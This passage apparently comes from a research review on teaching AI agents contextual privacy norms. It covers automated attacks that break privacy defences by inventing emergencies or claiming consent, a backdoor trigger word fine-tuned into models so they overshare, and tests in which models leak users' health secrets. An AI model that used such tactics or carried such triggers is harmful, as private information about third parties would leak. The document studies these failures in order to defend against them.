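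All three defences were weak against a determined attacker. Wen and colleagues had a program search for requests that got past them, and it found tactics such as inventing an emergency or claiming that the person had already consented. To train the instructor (Qwen3-4B) on these failures, they cut each failed conversation just before the bad advice, had the instructor try again and rewarded it according to what the agent did next. They trained the guard in a similar way and had another model rewrite the privacy prompt based on the prompt's failures.

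| Defence, after improvement | Private items protected, new scenarios | Shareable items shared, new scenarios | Private items protected, new attacks | Shareable items shared, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 80.7% | 8.8% | 94.9% |
| Privacy prompt | 85.1% | 82.7% | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| Guard | 83.6% | 69.0% | 50.3% | 81.0% |
| Instructor | 94.2% | 80.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |

These figures come from the same test with the same agent model, GPT-4.1-mini, so they can be compared directly. On ordinary requests, the improved prompt came fairly close to the instructor and costs much less to run. The instructor's main advantage was under attack. The guard made the agent less helpful because it blocked messages without explaining what was wrong, so the agent sometimes kept rewriting and resending the same message until it gave up.

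Wen and colleagues prefer a single score that combines the two measures:

*appropriate disclosure = 2 × shareable items shared ÷ (all items shared + all shareable items)*

This score penalizes leaks too little, so the separate measures are more informative. If a scenario has two shareable items and one private one, an agent that reveals all three gets 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 2), or 80%. In the researchers' first experiment, attacks cut the undefended agent's protection of private items from 35.5% to 8.8%, but the combined score stayed at 66%.

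In another of their experiments, the reward covered only withholding. The instructor protected 97.4% of private items, but the agent shared just 48.0% of what it should have. Leak rate alone is therefore a bad measure for both training and testing.

The rewards were based on labels from PrivacyLens and GPT-5. But the training used only 15 scenarios, far too few to teach a model the norms of family, work and medicine. Wen and colleagues think the training strengthened knowledge that Qwen3-4B already had. If so, the instructor applies undocumented norms from Qwen's original training text.

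### Models that recognise a norm and break it

If models already have the relevant knowledge, researchers might be able to find it inside them. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, or probe, to detect a property from these numbers. They can also steer a model by adding numbers that shift its activations in a chosen direction.

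*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* applies both techniques to four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The researchers wrote 500 pairs of practices. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression either with a consulting specialist or with friends at a dinner party. The probe read the model's activations as it completed a sentence about whether the practice was acceptable. The best probes separated the proper flows from the improper ones perfectly. On ConfAIde's vignettes, which the probe was not trained on, it scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

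The same models then played characters. In one scene, Alex has told the model's character about an eating disorder and asked for secrecy. At a team lunch, a colleague asks why Alex has been away so much. Llama-3.1-8B revealed private information in 42.5% of such scenes. In ConfAIde's scenarios about keeping secrets, the four models revealed private information in 24–39% of cases. The researchers call this a "privacy awareness gap" and conclude that the models can identify the norm but don't follow it.

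The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The probe read the activations when the prompt asked for a privacy judgement, but the leaks happened when nobody asked for one. So the model may have ignored the norm at the lunch table, or it may never have considered it. Probing the activations during the role-play could show which. A reminder to think about privacy might prevent the leaks if the model never considered the norm, but not if it ignored it.

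The researchers also looked for the five parameters, concentrating on information type, recipient and transmission principle, and found that each of these three had its own region of the activations. A classifier for recipients identified them almost perfectly from the recipient region, but did no better than chance with the other two parameters. This shows that the model represents who is asking separately from what they are asking about, but not that it represents which recipients are proper, since distinguishing a journalist from a specialist requires no norm.

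Steering in all three directions at once cut Llama's leak rate on the researchers' own scenes from 42.5% to 0.5%. (The paper's introduction gives 5%, but only 0.5% fits the reported improvement of 98.8%.) At half strength, it cut the leak rate on ConfAIde from 24.1% to 2.6%. Steering in only one of the directions raised the ConfAIde rate to 53–63%. Adding the sender and subject directions weakened the effect on the researchers' own scenes, and they infer that these two parameters do not govern whether a flow is appropriate. Under the theory, however, the wrong sender alone can make a flow a breach, as with the computer technician who sends out a patient's heart tests.

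Results in an appendix undermine this success. When the researchers gave the steered Llama 200 ordinary instructions unrelated to privacy, its average helpfulness fell from 4.58 out of 5 to 1.04 at half strength. At full strength it scored 1.00, the minimum, for helpfulness, coherence and relevance. A model this impaired avoids revealing private information because it can hardly write a sentence. It is hard to see how GPT-4o-mini, the judge, rated 90% of its replies to the privacy scenes as appropriate. The researchers suggest gentler settings, but every setting they tested for general use ruined the model's answers. Probing is therefore a promising way to study these failures, but this kind of steering isn't yet a usable defence.

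### Harmless training that damages privacy

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further for a particular job. *Privacy Collapse* shows that this can destroy the model's judgement about flows even if the new training data contain no privacy violations.

The main experiment used 3,000 invented requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful replies. In one reply, the assistant asked the user before looking in emails or files, and in the other it looked without asking. The researchers fine-tuned copies of six models on each kind of reply and tested them on PrivacyLens, this time by having the model choose the right option. Training models to look without asking lowered accuracy by an average of 70% relative to the original model, and by 98% for GPT-4o-mini. Training them to ask first lowered it by less than 1.5%. On CIMemories, training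 models to look without asking caused an average drop of 15%.

One might say that the second set was not so harmless, because it taught the assistant to skip asking for permission. Other data are harder to explain away:

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| The same, with irrelevant demographic details about users | −33.3% | −22.1% |
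| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables for debugging | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Training on school mathematics problems did almost no damage. The researchers think the harmful training sets all teach a model to use any information it is given. In the debugging code, for instance, printing every variable is good practice, and the model may come to treat a user's medical history as another variable to print.

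A company would probably not notice the loss of privacy. Training on empathetic conversations or customer support changed the models' scores on a test of harmful behaviour by at most 2%, and their common sense stayed the same or improved. A firm that wanted a warmer assistant for its staff could therefore end up with one that tells the manager about the Crohn's diagnosis it used to withhold, yet still passes every routine check.

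The damage may also be deliberate. The researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger word appeared and then overshare. Someone who tampered with a company's training data could plant such a trigger.

The researchers scored each training example by how far it pushed a model away from privacy-preserving answers. The worst examples tended to be long, emotional, first-person conversations. Removing the worst tenth of the empathetic data reduced the drop for GPT-4o-mini from 24.3% to 14.9%. The researchers also tried putting examples of a very proactive assistant in the prompt instead of the training data, and found no measurable harm, even with 256 examples. A developer who wants a more proactive assistant may therefore do better to put examples in the prompt, and one who fine-tunes should repeat a privacy test afterwards. The tests were in English and most of the models are now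 old, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

### Learning a community's norms from its disapproval

All of these methods fix a model's norms before it interacts with the people it will deal with. A person who joins a new workplace instead learns its norms by watching colleagues and noticing when a remark is met with silence. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn norms this way.

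A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, joined a group of two agents running on GPT-5-nano. The group discussed difficult exam questions, and the newcomer answered more accurately when it could see the others' reasoning. But the group had a secret norm, such as including a smiley face, starting with the made-up word "gramblix" or using the word "true" exactly twice. If the newcomer's message broke the norm, the others replied only "No response." The 48 norms were deliberately silly, so that a model could not know them from its training.

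Remembering the last ten discussions was not enough, even with a model from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series. The researchers then added a separate module that worked out the norm and edited the newcomer's messages to fit. They tested four designs of this module with three models. Averaged across norms, Gemma 4 31B complied 69% of the time, and Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano about 35%. Inserting a symbol or fixed phrase was easiest (61%), and using a word an exact number of times was hardest (17%). Some differences look arbitrary. With one design, Qwen learned to start with "gramblix" 62% of the time but with "zorbax" less than 2%.

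The most successful design hardly used disapproval. It showed the module what the other agents had written and told it to make the newcomer's message consistent with it. In the next experiment, the researchers exposed a weakness of this approach by giving individual agents habits that nobody enforced, such as writing in lower case. The better a module followed the real norm, the more of these habits it also copied. Designs that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied somewhat fewer, but still could not reliably tell enforced norms from individual habits.

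Children imitate pointless actions too, but less often when doing so has a downside for them. Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The modules mostly kept copying these habits. For Gemma 4, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

Learning from disapproval or by imitation is riskier for privacy norms than for writing rules. An agent that learns from disapproval has to breach a norm first, which is harmless when it leaves out a smiley face but serious when it reveals a diagnosis. It may also never learn that anyone disapproved, because people often don't find out that their secret was shared. An agent that imitates two colleagues who chat freely about their own surgery might share the employee's illness, when the actual norm is that people may talk about *their own* health if they wish.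 For now, it would be safer for an agent to learn when to be more reserved by watching a community, and to ask its user before becoming less reserved.

### Flexible judgement and hidden norms

The methods differ in how easily someone can change the norm once they disagree with it.

| Method | Where the norm comes from | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Flow cards and PrivacyChecker | The model's original training, plus any guidelines in the prompt | Edit the prompt |
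| Lan and colleagues | GPT-4's lists of required and restricted information | Replace the lists and retrain |
| Wen and colleagues | Labels from PrivacyLens and GPT-5, and the instructor's original training | Relabel the scenarios and retrain the instructor |
| Wynn and colleagues | The messages and refusals of a particular group | The agent updates as the group changes |

The argument for letting the model judge is strongest in situations that no rule covers. The instructor in Wen and colleagues' system did well on 100 scenarios it had not trained on, and three of Lan and colleagues' four models leaked less on a test written by other people. Nobody had to foresee those scenarios and write rules for them. But only their details were new, since in both tests an agent does well if it supplies what a task needs and withholds other sensitive facts. Neither study reports separate results for cases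 like the hospital cook with salmonella, where a disclosure is justified even though it breaches the ordinary norm, so we don't know whether the trained models would disclose the information.

There is even less evidence that the learned norms suit other groups. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues made all their invented users residents of the United States to keep the norms simple, and GPT-4 wrote Lan and colleagues' scenarios without reference to any particular community. When the aunt asks about the mother's cancer, a model trained this way may give the same answer whether the family is reserved or open. Lan's thesis suggests describing local norms in the prompt or using a different list of restricted information for each organisation. Both ideas are sensible, but neither has been tried. Eriksson and colleagues found that models underestimate differences between societies even when the prompt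 names the society.

The thesis also proposes combining trained models with outside gatekeepers such as AirGapAgent, and that seems the best use of both. A clinic could use an ordinary program to decide which records an assistant may open and whom it may write to. Within those limits, the model would decide the content of its messages, which *Privacy Conductor* left unguarded.
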